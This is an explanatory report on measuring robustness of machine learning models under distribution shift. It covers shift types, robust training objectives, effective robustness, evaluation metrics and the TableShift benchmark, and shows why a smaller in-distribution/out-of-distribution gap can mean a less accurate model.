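# Robustness and accuracy under distribution shift: why a smaller gap can mean a less accurate model

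## What is a shift gap, and what do the methods that target it do?

When a machine learning model is applied to data from a new source, such as another hospital, school or region, the statistical properties of that data usually differ from those of the training data. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. It tends to reduce the model's accuracy, sometimes by a lot, and many training methods are designed to limit the drop.

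Tumour detection in lymph-node tissue is a common test case. The Camelyon17 dataset contains 455,954 small image patches from 50 microscope slides at five hospitals, with each patch labelled for whether its centre contains tumour. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image network on patches from three of the hospitals. The network correctly classified 96.6% of new patches from those three hospitals, but 78.7% of patches from one of the remaining hospitals and 67.3% from the other.

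Each hospital here is a domain, meaning a labelled source or group of data. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples from the same sources as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a source or group absent from training. For one fixed model,

$$\text{shift gap} = \text{OOD accuracy} - \text{ID accuracy}.$$

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) uses this sign convention. Most gaps are negative under it, and a "smaller" gap is one closer to zero. Subtraction gives the tumour network gaps of −17.9 and −29.3 percentage points at its two new hospitals.

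The 96.6% probably slightly overstates the network's accuracy, because Vadlamani and colleagues used the same held-out patches to measure it and to choose which saved version of the network to keep. Those patches also come from the same 30 slides as the training patches (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021, *Accuracy on the Line*). Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, the benchmark that put the data into this form, chose the saved version by its score at one of the unseen hospitals and obtained 93.2% ID and 70.3% OOD. Their OOD score had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs, so the difference between 67.3% and 70.3% matters little. In both studies, OOD accuracy was more than twenty points below ID accuracy.

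### Three kinds of shift and two ways to split a distribution

Write x for the input, y for the label and p(x, y) for how often each combination of the two occurs. The literature names three ways in which p(x, y) can change:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, p(x), while p(y given x) stays the same. A new scanner might produce pinker images, although two identical patches would still deserve the same label.
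- Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, p(y given x). Pathologists at two hospitals might draw the boundary of a tumour differently.
- Label shift is a change in the label rate, p(y), the share of examples that carry a given label. In the strict sense p(x given y) stays the same, so that tumours become more common but look as they did before.

Papers use these terms differently, which makes their results harder to compare than they look. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines all three strictly and requires p(x) to stay fixed under concept shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) drops that requirement and also counts the arrival of new classes as concept shift. Gardner and colleagues apply "label shift" to any change in p(y), regardless of what else changes in the distribution, and concede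 in a footnote that this is a slight abuse of the term.

There is a deeper difficulty. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the same joint distribution, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that predicts students' answers, sets side by side:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

Covariate shift and concept shift belong to the first split. Label shift belongs to the second. A list of all three therefore mixes two descriptions of one thing, and its items cannot be independent causes whose effects add up. The label rate in fact follows from the other two quantities:

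$$p(y) = \sum_x p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

Suppose a disease affects 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones at every hospital. The disease rate is then 20% at a hospital where half the patients are older and 26% at one where 80% are. Only the mix of patients differs, so this is a pure covariate shift. But p(y) has also changed by six percentage points, and anyone who compares the two label rates may well attribute the model's poor performance to that change.

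The same shift can also get different names, depending on how an analyst factors the data. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, a blood test comes back positive for 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people. At the first hospital half the patients are sick, so a positive result means an 80% chance of disease. At the second only one patient in ten is sick, so a positive result means a chance of about 31%. An analyst who factors the data as p(y)p(x given y), where x is the test result and y is whether the patient is sick, finds one change, in the share of patients who are sick, and reports label shift. An analyst who factors the same data as p(x)p(y given x) finds two changes and reports both covariate shift, because positive results fall from 50% of patients to 26%, and concept shift, because a positive result now means a lower chance of disease.

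Tamang and colleagues describe covariate and concept shift as independent, and their formula for the overall objective adds one term for each. Treating these two shifts as independent is defensible, since p(x) and p(y given x) can each change without the other, but it is no longer defensible once the sum includes a third term for p(y).

Knowing how the data arise can settle the choice of split. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, note that when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms, it is more sensible to treat p(x given y) as fixed and let p(y) vary. Even then, more than one split can be possible. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies shifts that multiply the old distribution by one factor depending only on x and another depending only on y. Covariate shift and label shift are the special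 cases in which one of the factors equals 1. Any shift in this family can be described as a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse, and how much p(y) changes in the label-shift step generally depends on the order chosen.

The kind of shift is easier to identify in some real cases than in others. In the tumour data, Miller and colleagues report that the training set, the ID test set and the OOD test set are all class-balanced, with tumour in half the patches. Label rates therefore cannot explain the drop at the test hospital, so tissue with the same label must look different there. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) tests models from one chest X-ray collection, CheXpert, on another, Chest-Xray14, whose 112,120 images come from different hospitals and scanners. The paper presents the pairing as a way to isolate one kind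 of shift, "sampling bias", but it also reports that disease prevalence, the angle of view and image contrast all differ markedly. Gardner and colleagues think that almost all real shifts are mixtures like this, in unknown proportions.

### What each method minimises

Training a model means choosing its parameters, θ, to minimize some quantity, and the methods differ in which quantity they minimize. Let ℓ_i(θ) be the loss on training example i, which grows as the prediction gets worse, and let R_e(θ) be the average loss within training domain e, known as the risk in that domain.

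**Ordinary training**, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all n training examples and ignores where each one came from:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta).$$

**Distributionally robust optimisation** (DRO) minimises the worst average loss over a set Q of reweightings of the training data:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q \in Q} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

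The weights q_i are non-negative and sum to 1, and the choice of Q determines how bad a case the model prepares for. Two choices are common. The set for conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, caps every weight. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) gives the cap as q_i ≤ p_i/α, where p_i is the original weight, so for equally weighted examples

$$Q_{\text{CVaR}} = \{\,q : q_i \le 1/(\alpha n)\,\}.$$

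With α = 0.1, no example can count for more than ten times its usual share, and the worst case puts all the weight on the tenth of the examples with the highest loss. The chi-squared set instead limits the total squared departure from equal weights, up to a constant that authors set differently:

$$Q_{\chi^2} = \Big\{\,q : n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(q_i - \tfrac{1}{n}\big)^2 \le \rho\,\Big\}.$$

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) presents algorithms for both sets. The number of gradient evaluations they require does not grow with the size of the training set. Neither version requires domain labels.

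**Group DRO** restricts the reweightings to named groups, here the domains, and so minimises the loss of whichever group fares worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{e} \; R_e(\theta).$$

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) starts from all possible mixtures of the groups. A mixture's average loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the highest group loss, and the worst mixture is always a single group. The paper uses groups because a broader set Q can lead to training a model for distributions that would never occur in practice. On the tumour task, Group DRO concentrates on the training hospital with the highest loss.

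The remaining methods look for something that stays constant across domains. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, motivate the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so a network can classify most photographs correctly by their landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. The landscape is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but not reliably in new domains. If 80% of the cows in one collection stand on grass and 90% in another, that difference reveals that the landscape is spurious, but a method can use it only if the collections are kept separate during training.

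**Invariant risk minimisation** (IRM) looks for an internal representation of the input on top of which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every domain. Its practical version trains a predictor Φ with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big( R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1} \big\rVert^2 \Big).$$

The penalty measures how much the loss on a domain could fall if the predictor were rescaled for that domain alone. It is zero when a slight rescaling would not lower the loss on any domain.

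**Variance risk extrapolation** (VREx), from Krueger and colleagues, penalises differences between the domains' losses directly:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{e} R_e(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big).$$

**Alignment of representations** penalises a distance D between the distributions of the network's internal features, φ(x), in different domains:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{e} R_e(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{e<e'} D\big(P_e(\varphi(x)),\,P_{e'}(\varphi(x))\big).$$

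The members of this family differ in D. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) as using a second, adversarial network to match the features, and CORAL as matching their means and covariances. MMD is named after the maximum mean discrepancy, a general statistical distance between two samples. If alignment gives every domain the same distribution of features, the model must predict each label at the same rate in every domain. Krueger and colleagues point out that this is a mistake when p(y) differs between domains.

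**Inter-domain Mixup** leaves the loss alone and changes the data. It trains on blends of two examples i and j from a randomly chosen pair of domains, with the labels blended in the same random proportion t:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{i,j,t}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(t x_i + (1-t)x_j),\; t y_i + (1-t)y_j\big).$$

ERM and plain DRO need only labelled examples. Group DRO, IRM, VREx, alignment and inter-domain Mixup also need a domain label on every training example and at least two training domains, since with one domain there is nothing to compare. A hospital that has only its own records therefore can't use them. Methods that use several labelled domains to do well on unseen ones are called domain generalisation methods. They use no data from the unseen domains during training, whereas domain adaptation methods can use unlabelled examples from the new domain.

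### Two ways to close a gap

This trade-off is separate from an older one in research on adversarial robustness, where someone deliberately alters the inputs, usually slightly, to make a model fail. In the hospital case, the new data differ because they come from a different hospital, and nobody has tampered with the slides.

A shift gap is the difference between two accuracies, so a change in either one can shrink it. Suppose a new method raises the tumour network's accuracy at the harder new hospital from 67.3% to 80% and leaves its accuracy at the familiar hospitals at 96.6%. The gap shrinks to −16.6 points. Now suppose another method lowers accuracy at the familiar hospitals to 83.9% and leaves the new hospital at 67.3%. The gap is again −16.6 points, although accuracy at the new hospital has not improved. A coin toss scores 50% on both of these class-balanced test sets and so has no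 gap. The penalties in IRM, VREx and alignment do not by themselves prevent a network from closing the gap by losing accuracy. They are all zero for a network that ignores the image and gives every patch a tumour probability of one half, and only the ordinary loss term discourages that solution.

Gardner and colleagues concluded from their tabular benchmark, TableShift, that robustness methods tend to shrink shift gaps by lowering accuracy on familiar data. Krueger and colleagues also expect VREx to raise the loss on the domains where a model does best, but they argue that this can be necessary for good accuracy elsewhere, because a model that stops using a spurious feature also loses whatever accuracy that feature added on familiar data.

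## How should a shift gap be measured?

In an invented example, one model scores 90% on in-distribution (ID) data and 80% on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, a second scores 82% and 78%, and a third scores 75% on both. Their gaps are −10, −4 and 0 percentage points, so each model looks more robust than the one before it, but each is less accurate on both kinds of data. A hospital that wants a model for slides from elsewhere should choose the first, because it has the highest OOD accuracy despite having the widest gap.

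The gap alone therefore cannot rank models, and studies need to report both accuracies for every method.

Real results can look much like the invented ones. Koh and colleagues trained networks on RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells, to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells had received. The OOD images come from experimental batches that were not used in training. The last column shows the gap, which is the difference between in-distribution and OOD accuracy.

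| Method | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.9 | 29.9 | −6.0 |
| CORAL | 34.0 | 28.4 | −5.6 |
| Group DRO | 28.1 | 23.0 | −5.1 |
| IRM | 9.9 | 8.2 | −1.7 |

IRM has the smallest gap and ordinary training has the largest. The smaller a method's gap, the lower its ID and OOD accuracy. IRM narrowed the gap by 4.3 points because its ID accuracy fell by 26.0 points and its OOD accuracy fell by only 21.7.

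A smaller gap can also partly reflect real improvement. On iWildCam, a set of photographs from wildlife cameras, CORAL lowered the ID score from 47.0 to 43.5 and raised the OOD score from 31.0 to 32.8. The score is macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones. The gap shrank by 5.3 points, 3.5 from the drop at familiar cameras and 1.8 from the gain at new ones.

### Is the new data harder, or does the model fail to transfer?

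So far the comparison has used one model and two test sets. If the model does worse on data from the new source, it may have learned patterns that don't carry over, or the new data may be harder for any model. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which farmers plant more densely in some regions. Densely packed heads are harder to tell apart in a photograph, wherever the model was trained.

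A second model, trained on the target, separates these two explanations. Write A(S→T) for the accuracy at target T of a model trained on source S. Then

$$A(S{\to}T) - A(S{\to}S) = \underbrace{A(S{\to}T) - A(T{\to}T)}_{\text{failure to transfer}} + \underbrace{A(T{\to}T) - A(S{\to}S)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}.$$

The left-hand side is the shift gap defined earlier. The transfer term holds the test data fixed and changes only the training data, so it measures how much accuracy the model loses by being trained on a different distribution from the test data.

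A fair comparison needs about as many labelled examples from the target as from the source, and Koh and colleagues could not get that many for any of their ten datasets. Where possible, they instead replaced part of the training set with target examples, kept its size the same, and tested on the remaining target examples. A model trained this way has to fit both distributions at once, so it may do somewhat worse on the target than a model trained only on target data.

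In the wheat data, the training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from Australia and North America. A model trained only on the European photographs scored 77.1% on new European images and 49.6% on half of the overseas images. A model that had also trained on the other half of the overseas images scored 63.3%. About 13.7 points of the 27.5-point drop therefore reflect a failure to transfer, and the other 13.8 reflect a harder task. The split varies a lot between sites. At one Canadian site, the European model did almost as well as the mixed one (77.1% against 78.3%). At one site in the United States, even the mixed model scored only 34.7%, which Koh and colleagues attribute to strong contrast in the photographs and wheat heads hidden under leaves.

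A model that transferred as well as the mixed one would still score about 14 points lower overseas than in Europe. A method that aims for a gap of zero must also remove those 14 points, and the easiest way to do that is to lower the model's score in Europe.

The new data can also be easier than the old. On RxRx1, the mixed model scored 39.8% on the new batches, higher than the ordinary model's 35.9% on familiar ones, because the new batches contain more of a cell type that the models handle well. The ordinary gap of 6.0 points therefore understates the accuracy lost to the shift, which is closer to 9.9 points.

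For the tumour data, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, and average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Results varied widely between training runs, but the rise suggests that much of the drop at that hospital is a failure to transfer. One slide is probably too little to show the full extent of that failure.

Sometimes the transfer term is close to zero. Koh and colleagues also examined New York police records of pedestrian stops, where the task is to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations, and training specifically on the groups or places with the worst results did not reduce the disparities. Koh and colleagues attribute them to noisier data, possibly a product of biased policing. Methods for handling distribution shift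 can't be expected to close a gap of this kind.

Most studies have too few target labels for any of this, so they report one model's accuracy on two test sets. That is enough to compare methods, since a hard target is equally hard for all of them, but it is a poor estimate of how much harm the shift itself does.

### Effective robustness

On RxRx1, all four methods keep a similar share of their ID accuracy on the new batches, between 82% and 84%. IRM has the smallest gap because its ID accuracy is the lowest. To tell whether a method has made a model more robust, one needs to know how an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would do on the new data.

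Effective robustness is the difference between a model's actual accuracy under shift and the accuracy predicted from its performance on the original test set. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) applied it to models for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

1. Train many ordinary models on the source data, with different designs, sizes and lengths of training. Measure the ID and OOD accuracy of each.
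2. Transform each accuracy a, either with the logit, ln(a/(1−a)), or with the probit, Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Both stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them.
3. Plot transformed OOD accuracy against transformed ID accuracy and fit a straight line with slope w and intercept b.
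4. For the model f under test, read the predicted OOD accuracy off the line, convert it back to a percentage, and subtract it from the actual OOD accuracy.

With the logit, whose inverse is the function expit, the result is

$$\rho(f) = \text{OOD}(f) - \text{expit}\big(w\,\text{logit}(\text{ID}(f)) + b\big).$$

Suppose ordinary models lie on a line with slope 1 that passes through 90% ID and 80% OOD accuracy. The shift then multiplies an ordinary model's odds of a correct answer by 4/9, so a model with 90% ID accuracy goes from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 4 to 1. An ordinary model with 82% ID accuracy would reach 66.9% OOD, and one with 75% would reach 57.1%. The three invented models from earlier therefore have an effective robustness of 0, 11.1 and 17.9 points.

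This is the same order as the ranking by gap, but the first model is still the one to deploy. Effective robustness measures something different from OOD accuracy. It shows that whatever produced the third model did more than lower its overall accuracy, and a researcher might look for a way to keep that benefit without losing ID accuracy.

On the same line, the gap can also shrink without any change in robustness. Ordinary models at 75%, 90% and 99% ID accuracy have gaps of −17.9, −10 and −1.2 points, but all three have an effective robustness of zero.

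All of this depends on ordinary models lying on a line. Miller and colleagues tested that in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. For each pair of datasets, they trained models independently on the first, tested them on both, and plotted the two accuracies on probit axes. The table gives R², the share of the variation in probit-transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

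| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
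| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the strength of regularisation, the length of training or the amount of data from the same source moved models along the line but not off it. A robustness method that only impedes training should therefore move a model down the line, lowering both accuracies. Better ordinary training moves a model up the line, and most gains in OOD accuracy seem to come about this way. On the ImageNet shifts that came from collecting new datasets, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found that most robustness methods gave no effective robustness. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, though some models trained on more data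 showed no benefit.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line might appear. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the inputs with label y form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with mean yμ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ of length 1 then has ID accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). In the new data, replace μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ with γσ. Substitution gives

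$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

The last term differs between classifiers, but it shrinks roughly as 1/√d because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any weights chosen without knowledge of it. This leaves a straight line on probit axes with slope α/γ. On this argument, a model might rise above the line by learning from extra data that carry information about Δ.

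### Where the line breaks or bends

On the tumour data, ID and OOD accuracy do not follow a line. Miller and colleagues trained many networks on these data and found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, but strong augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced it. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide resemble each other, so the test set has fewer independent examples than its size suggests. Without a line to predict OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, effective robustness is undefined for this dataset, the one this report has used most. Robustness on it has to be judged from the two accuracies and their spread between runs.

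Some artificial corruptions also disrupt the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction to the CIFAR-10 test images, the linear fit had an R² of 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93. Their Gaussian model predicts this. Natural images vary a great deal in some directions and little in others, and a classifier can get useful information from the low-variance directions. Noise of equal strength in every direction obscures that information, so it harms classifiers that depend on it much more than others with the same ID accuracy. Noise with the images' covariance weakens the information in every direction by the same proportion.

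In other cases the relation is tight but curved. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied subpopulation shifts, in which the new data contain the same groups as the training data in different proportions. On each of six image datasets they trained 500 models with a 90/10 mix of a majority and a minority group, and tested them on a 50/50 mix. If M and m are a model's accuracies on the majority and the minority, then

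$$\text{ID} = 0.9M + 0.1m, \qquad \text{OOD} = 0.5M + 0.5m, \qquad \text{OOD} - \text{ID} = -0.4\,(M - m).$$

The gap in this design is −0.4 times the difference between the groups. When M and m were plotted against each other, they formed a curve that Liang and colleagues call a moon shape. The arithmetic does not require this shape. Tossing a coin to decide which of two models answers each question would produce points on the straight line between them, but the points for the trained models were well away from such lines.

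The curve was most pronounced where the training data contained a spurious feature, for instance when most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. Strengthening that correlation in controlled experiments made the relation more curved. In part of the range, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. If M rises from 90% to 96% while m falls from 70% to 62%, for example, ID accuracy rises from 88.0% to 92.6% but OOD accuracy falls from 80% to 79%. A straight line fitted to a curved relation also predicts values that are too high in some places and too low in others, so an ordinary model may appear to have positive or negative effective robustness.

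### Models that learned from different data

Effective robustness assumes that the ID test set matches every model's training data. This is not true of models such as CLIP, which learn from captioned images and can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet. Earlier studies still used ImageNet as the ID test set for these models and found large gains in effective robustness.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the conclusion depends on the choice of ID test set. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test set. The YFCC models mostly lay higher and looked more robust when the ID test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when it was drawn from YFCC, even though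 the models and their OOD scores were the same. A model does worse on an ID test set that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a lower OOD accuracy for it, and its actual OOD accuracy looks high by comparison.

Their remedy is to use both ID test sets and fit a plane instead of a line. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two,

$$\text{logit}(\text{predicted OOD}) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b.$$

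For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, average effective robustness over four OOD test sets fell from 5.96 points to about 0. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982. An extra predictor always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so predictions for models that Shi and colleagues left out of the fit are a better test. The plane predicted these more accurately too, with the average error for downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION falling from 22.59 points to 2.63.

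The correction requires knowing what data each model was trained on, which developers of large models often keep private. It also assumes that the two ID test sets resemble each other more than either resembles the OOD data. Shi and colleagues apply it only where ID and OOD accuracy are linearly related among models with the same training data, since on other shifts the relation may be weak or even inverse. Some methods for adapting pretrained models still had an advantage of several points on the new measure, and Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about those methods.

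### Metrics, error bars and matched comparisons

Whether there is a gap at all can depend on the metric. In the wildlife photographs, Group DRO's average accuracy was 71.6% at familiar cameras and 72.7% at new ones, but its macro F1 fell from 37.5 to 23.9. About a third of the images contain no animal and a few species dominate the rest, so a model can keep its average accuracy while it gets much worse at recognising rare species. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because rare and endangered animals are often the ones that ecologists most need to monitor.

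For tasks with two labels, three metrics are common:

- **Accuracy** is the share of correct answers. It can move with the label rate even if the model is exactly as good on each label as before.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the accuracy on positive examples and the accuracy on negative examples. A change in the label rate alone leaves it where it was.
- **ROC-AUC** is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It depends only on how the model orders examples, so neither the label rate alone nor the threshold for a positive answer affects it.

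ROC-AUC ignores the classification threshold, so it can stay the same when accuracy falls sharply. Suppose a new scanner causes the tumour network to halve every tumour probability. No patch now scores above 0.5, so the network finds no tumours and its accuracy on a balanced test set is 50%. The order of the patches is unchanged, and so is the ROC-AUC. Koh and colleagues rejected ROC-AUC within subgroups for a test of toxic-comment detectors for a similar reason, because it assumes that a classifier can set a separate threshold for each group. ROC-AUC is still useful alongside accuracy. If accuracy drops and ROC-AUC does not, the model can still tell the two labels apart, and a new threshold may recover much of the lost accuracy.

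OOD test sets are often small enough that chance alone can produce a gap. Miller and colleagues put 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals around every accuracy. Each interval contains all the true accuracies for which the observed number of correct answers would not be unusually high or low. The interval runs from roughly 74% to 85% for 160 correct answers out of 200, and from about 79% to 81% for 8,000 out of 10,000. Uncertainty from both test sets contributes to uncertainty in the gap. When two methods share a test set, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If one method alone is right on 12 examples and the other alone on 8, the difference could easily be luck.

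These intervals assume that examples are independent, but they often aren't. The tumour test set has 85,054 patches, which gives an interval of about ±0.3 points around 70.3%. But the patches come from ten slides at one hospital, and retraining with a different random seed changes the score by far more than 0.3 points. Koh and colleagues ran each method ten times and got average OOD accuracies of 70.3% for ordinary training and 68.4% for Group DRO. Each average has a standard error of at least two points, so the difference is too small to show which method is more accurate.

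The way researchers select models can matter as much as the method. Koh and colleagues obtained their 93.2% ID and 70.3% OOD on the tumour data by tuning the network on a separate unseen hospital. When they tuned it on patches from the training hospitals instead, it scored 98.7% and 65.8%. The gap was ten points wider with the same training objective, and more than half of that difference came from higher ID accuracy. Comparisons between methods are fair only if all the methods use the same selection rule.

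Measuring a shift gap also requires suitable controls. On the toxic-comment data, Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst of 16 groups from 56.0% to 70.0%. Ordinary training with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments reached 69.2%, so balancing the classes produced almost all of the gain without a robust objective.

Average gaps can also mislead when methods are tested on different tasks. Domain generalisation methods, for example, cannot run on tasks with a single training domain. Suppose ordinary training has a gap of −2 points on one task and −20 on another, for an average of −11. A domain generalisation method that can run only on the first task, and has a gap of −3 there, will have a much better average even though it did worse on the only task they share. Averaging only over shared tasks avoids this problem.

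Labels from the new source are expensive, so several algorithms try to estimate OOD accuracy from unlabelled data, using for instance the model's confidence. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *ODP-Bench* that earlier studies tested these algorithms on different models, datasets and metrics, so they assembled 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets as a common benchmark. Most of the ten algorithms they tested did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, so for now a hospital that wants to know its own gap still has to label some of its slides.

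### One new dataset or several?

Even a careful measurement on one OOD test set may reveal little about results on another. Simple correlations between test sets are not enough to test this, because a generally better model tends to do better on all of them. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, removed that common factor. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding how two sentences are logically related, such as whether one follows from the other. They trained OPT and OLMo2 language models on small samples from one of two datasets. At intervals during training, they tested the models on that dataset and seven others.

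For each OOD dataset d, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts the OOD score from the ID score at the same moment t in training. The residual is how far the actual score lies above or below the curve:

$$e_t^{d} = \text{OOD}_t^{d} - f_d(\text{ID}_t).$$

This is similar to effective robustness, but it uses moments in training instead of separate models. The correlation between the residuals for two datasets is their partial correlation. If robustness were one general quality, a model that did better than expected on one dataset should tend to do so on the others, and the partial correlations should be mostly positive.

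The partial correlations between test sets followed no clear pattern. The same pair could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and using larger models or a different training set did not make the results more consistent. Accuracy also differed between test sets. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on one OOD dataset, MNLI, and 49.7% on another, PAWS, where guessing would give 50%.

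The evidence is narrower than the paper's title. It covers one task and models of at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the models' training data included the test sets. Some scores stayed near 50% throughout, and their residuals may be mostly noise. The study also compares moments within a training run, so it does not directly show that a training method that helps on one dataset will fail to help on another, but it does remove the usual reason for assuming that the benefit will carry over. A hospital that plans to use a model at one known site can test it on that site's data alone. A claim that a method makes models robust to distribution shift in general requires results on several OOD datasets, with both accuracies reported for each.

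## What did the TableShift study find, and does it hold on matched tasks?

Gardner and colleagues concluded that robustness methods shrink shift gaps by lowering ID accuracy, which is the best-known statement of the trade-off. They published ID and out-of-distribution accuracy for 19 methods on up to 15 tasks, so anyone can check this conclusion against the per-task results. When the methods are compared on the same tasks, robustness methods still lose ID accuracy, but the reduction in their average gaps mostly disappears, because the published averages cover different tasks for different methods.

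### Fifteen tasks and nineteen methods

TableShift consists of tabular data (rows and columns), such as survey answers and hospital records. Every task is a yes-or-no prediction. The gaps in this table are for a tuned tree model, XGBoost or LightGBM, whichever did better on ID validation data.

| Task | What the model predicts | What separates the domains | Several training domains? | Gap (points) |
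|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | Yes | −34.5 |
| College Scorecard | Low degree completion rate | Type of institution | Yes | −11.2 |
| ICU Mortality | Death during the hospital visit | Insurance type | Yes | −6.3 |
| Hospital Readmission | Return of a diabetic patient within 30 days | Source of admission | Yes | −5.9 |
| Diabetes | Diabetes diagnosis | Race | Yes | −4.5 |
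| ICU Length of Stay | A long stay in intensive care | Insurance type | Yes | −3.4 |
| Voting | Whether a person voted for president | Region | Yes | −2.6 |
| Food Stamps | Receipt of food stamps | Region | Yes | −2.4 |
| Unemployment | Unemployment | Education level | Yes | −1.3 |
| Income | Income of at least $56,000 | Region | Yes | −1.3 |
| HELOC | Repayment of a home equity loan | Estimated credit risk | No | −22.6 |
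| Public Health Insurance | Insurance coverage | Disability status | No | −14.5 |
| Sepsis | Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | No | −6.1 |
| Childhood Lead | High level of lead in the blood | Poverty level | No | −5.1 |
| Hypertension | High blood pressure | Body mass index | No | −4.4 |

These gaps are not typical of tabular data, because Gardner and colleagues included a task only if tuned tree models had a statistically significant gap on it. When a dataset had no obvious domain to hold out, they tried each candidate and favoured those that gave the tree models the widest gaps. This selection probably also puts tree models at a slight disadvantage, since another method might find those splits easier.

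The 19 methods fall into four families:

- Four are standard baselines. Three of them (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) are gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The fourth is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network of fully connected layers.
- Five are neural networks designed or adapted for tables: SAINT, TabTransformer, NODE, FT-Transformer and a tabular ResNet.
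- Four are forms of DRO. Plain DRO uses the chi-squared or CVaR set, and Group DRO uses the domains as its groups. Label Group DRO uses the two labels as its groups instead, and adversarial label DRO looks for the worst reweighting of the labels.
- Six are domain generalisation methods: DANN, IRM, inter-domain Mixup, VREx, CORAL and MMD.

The models in the last two families all use an MLP as their network, so the plain MLP is the right control for them. Comparing them with CatBoost would mix the effect of the training objective with the effect of using trees.

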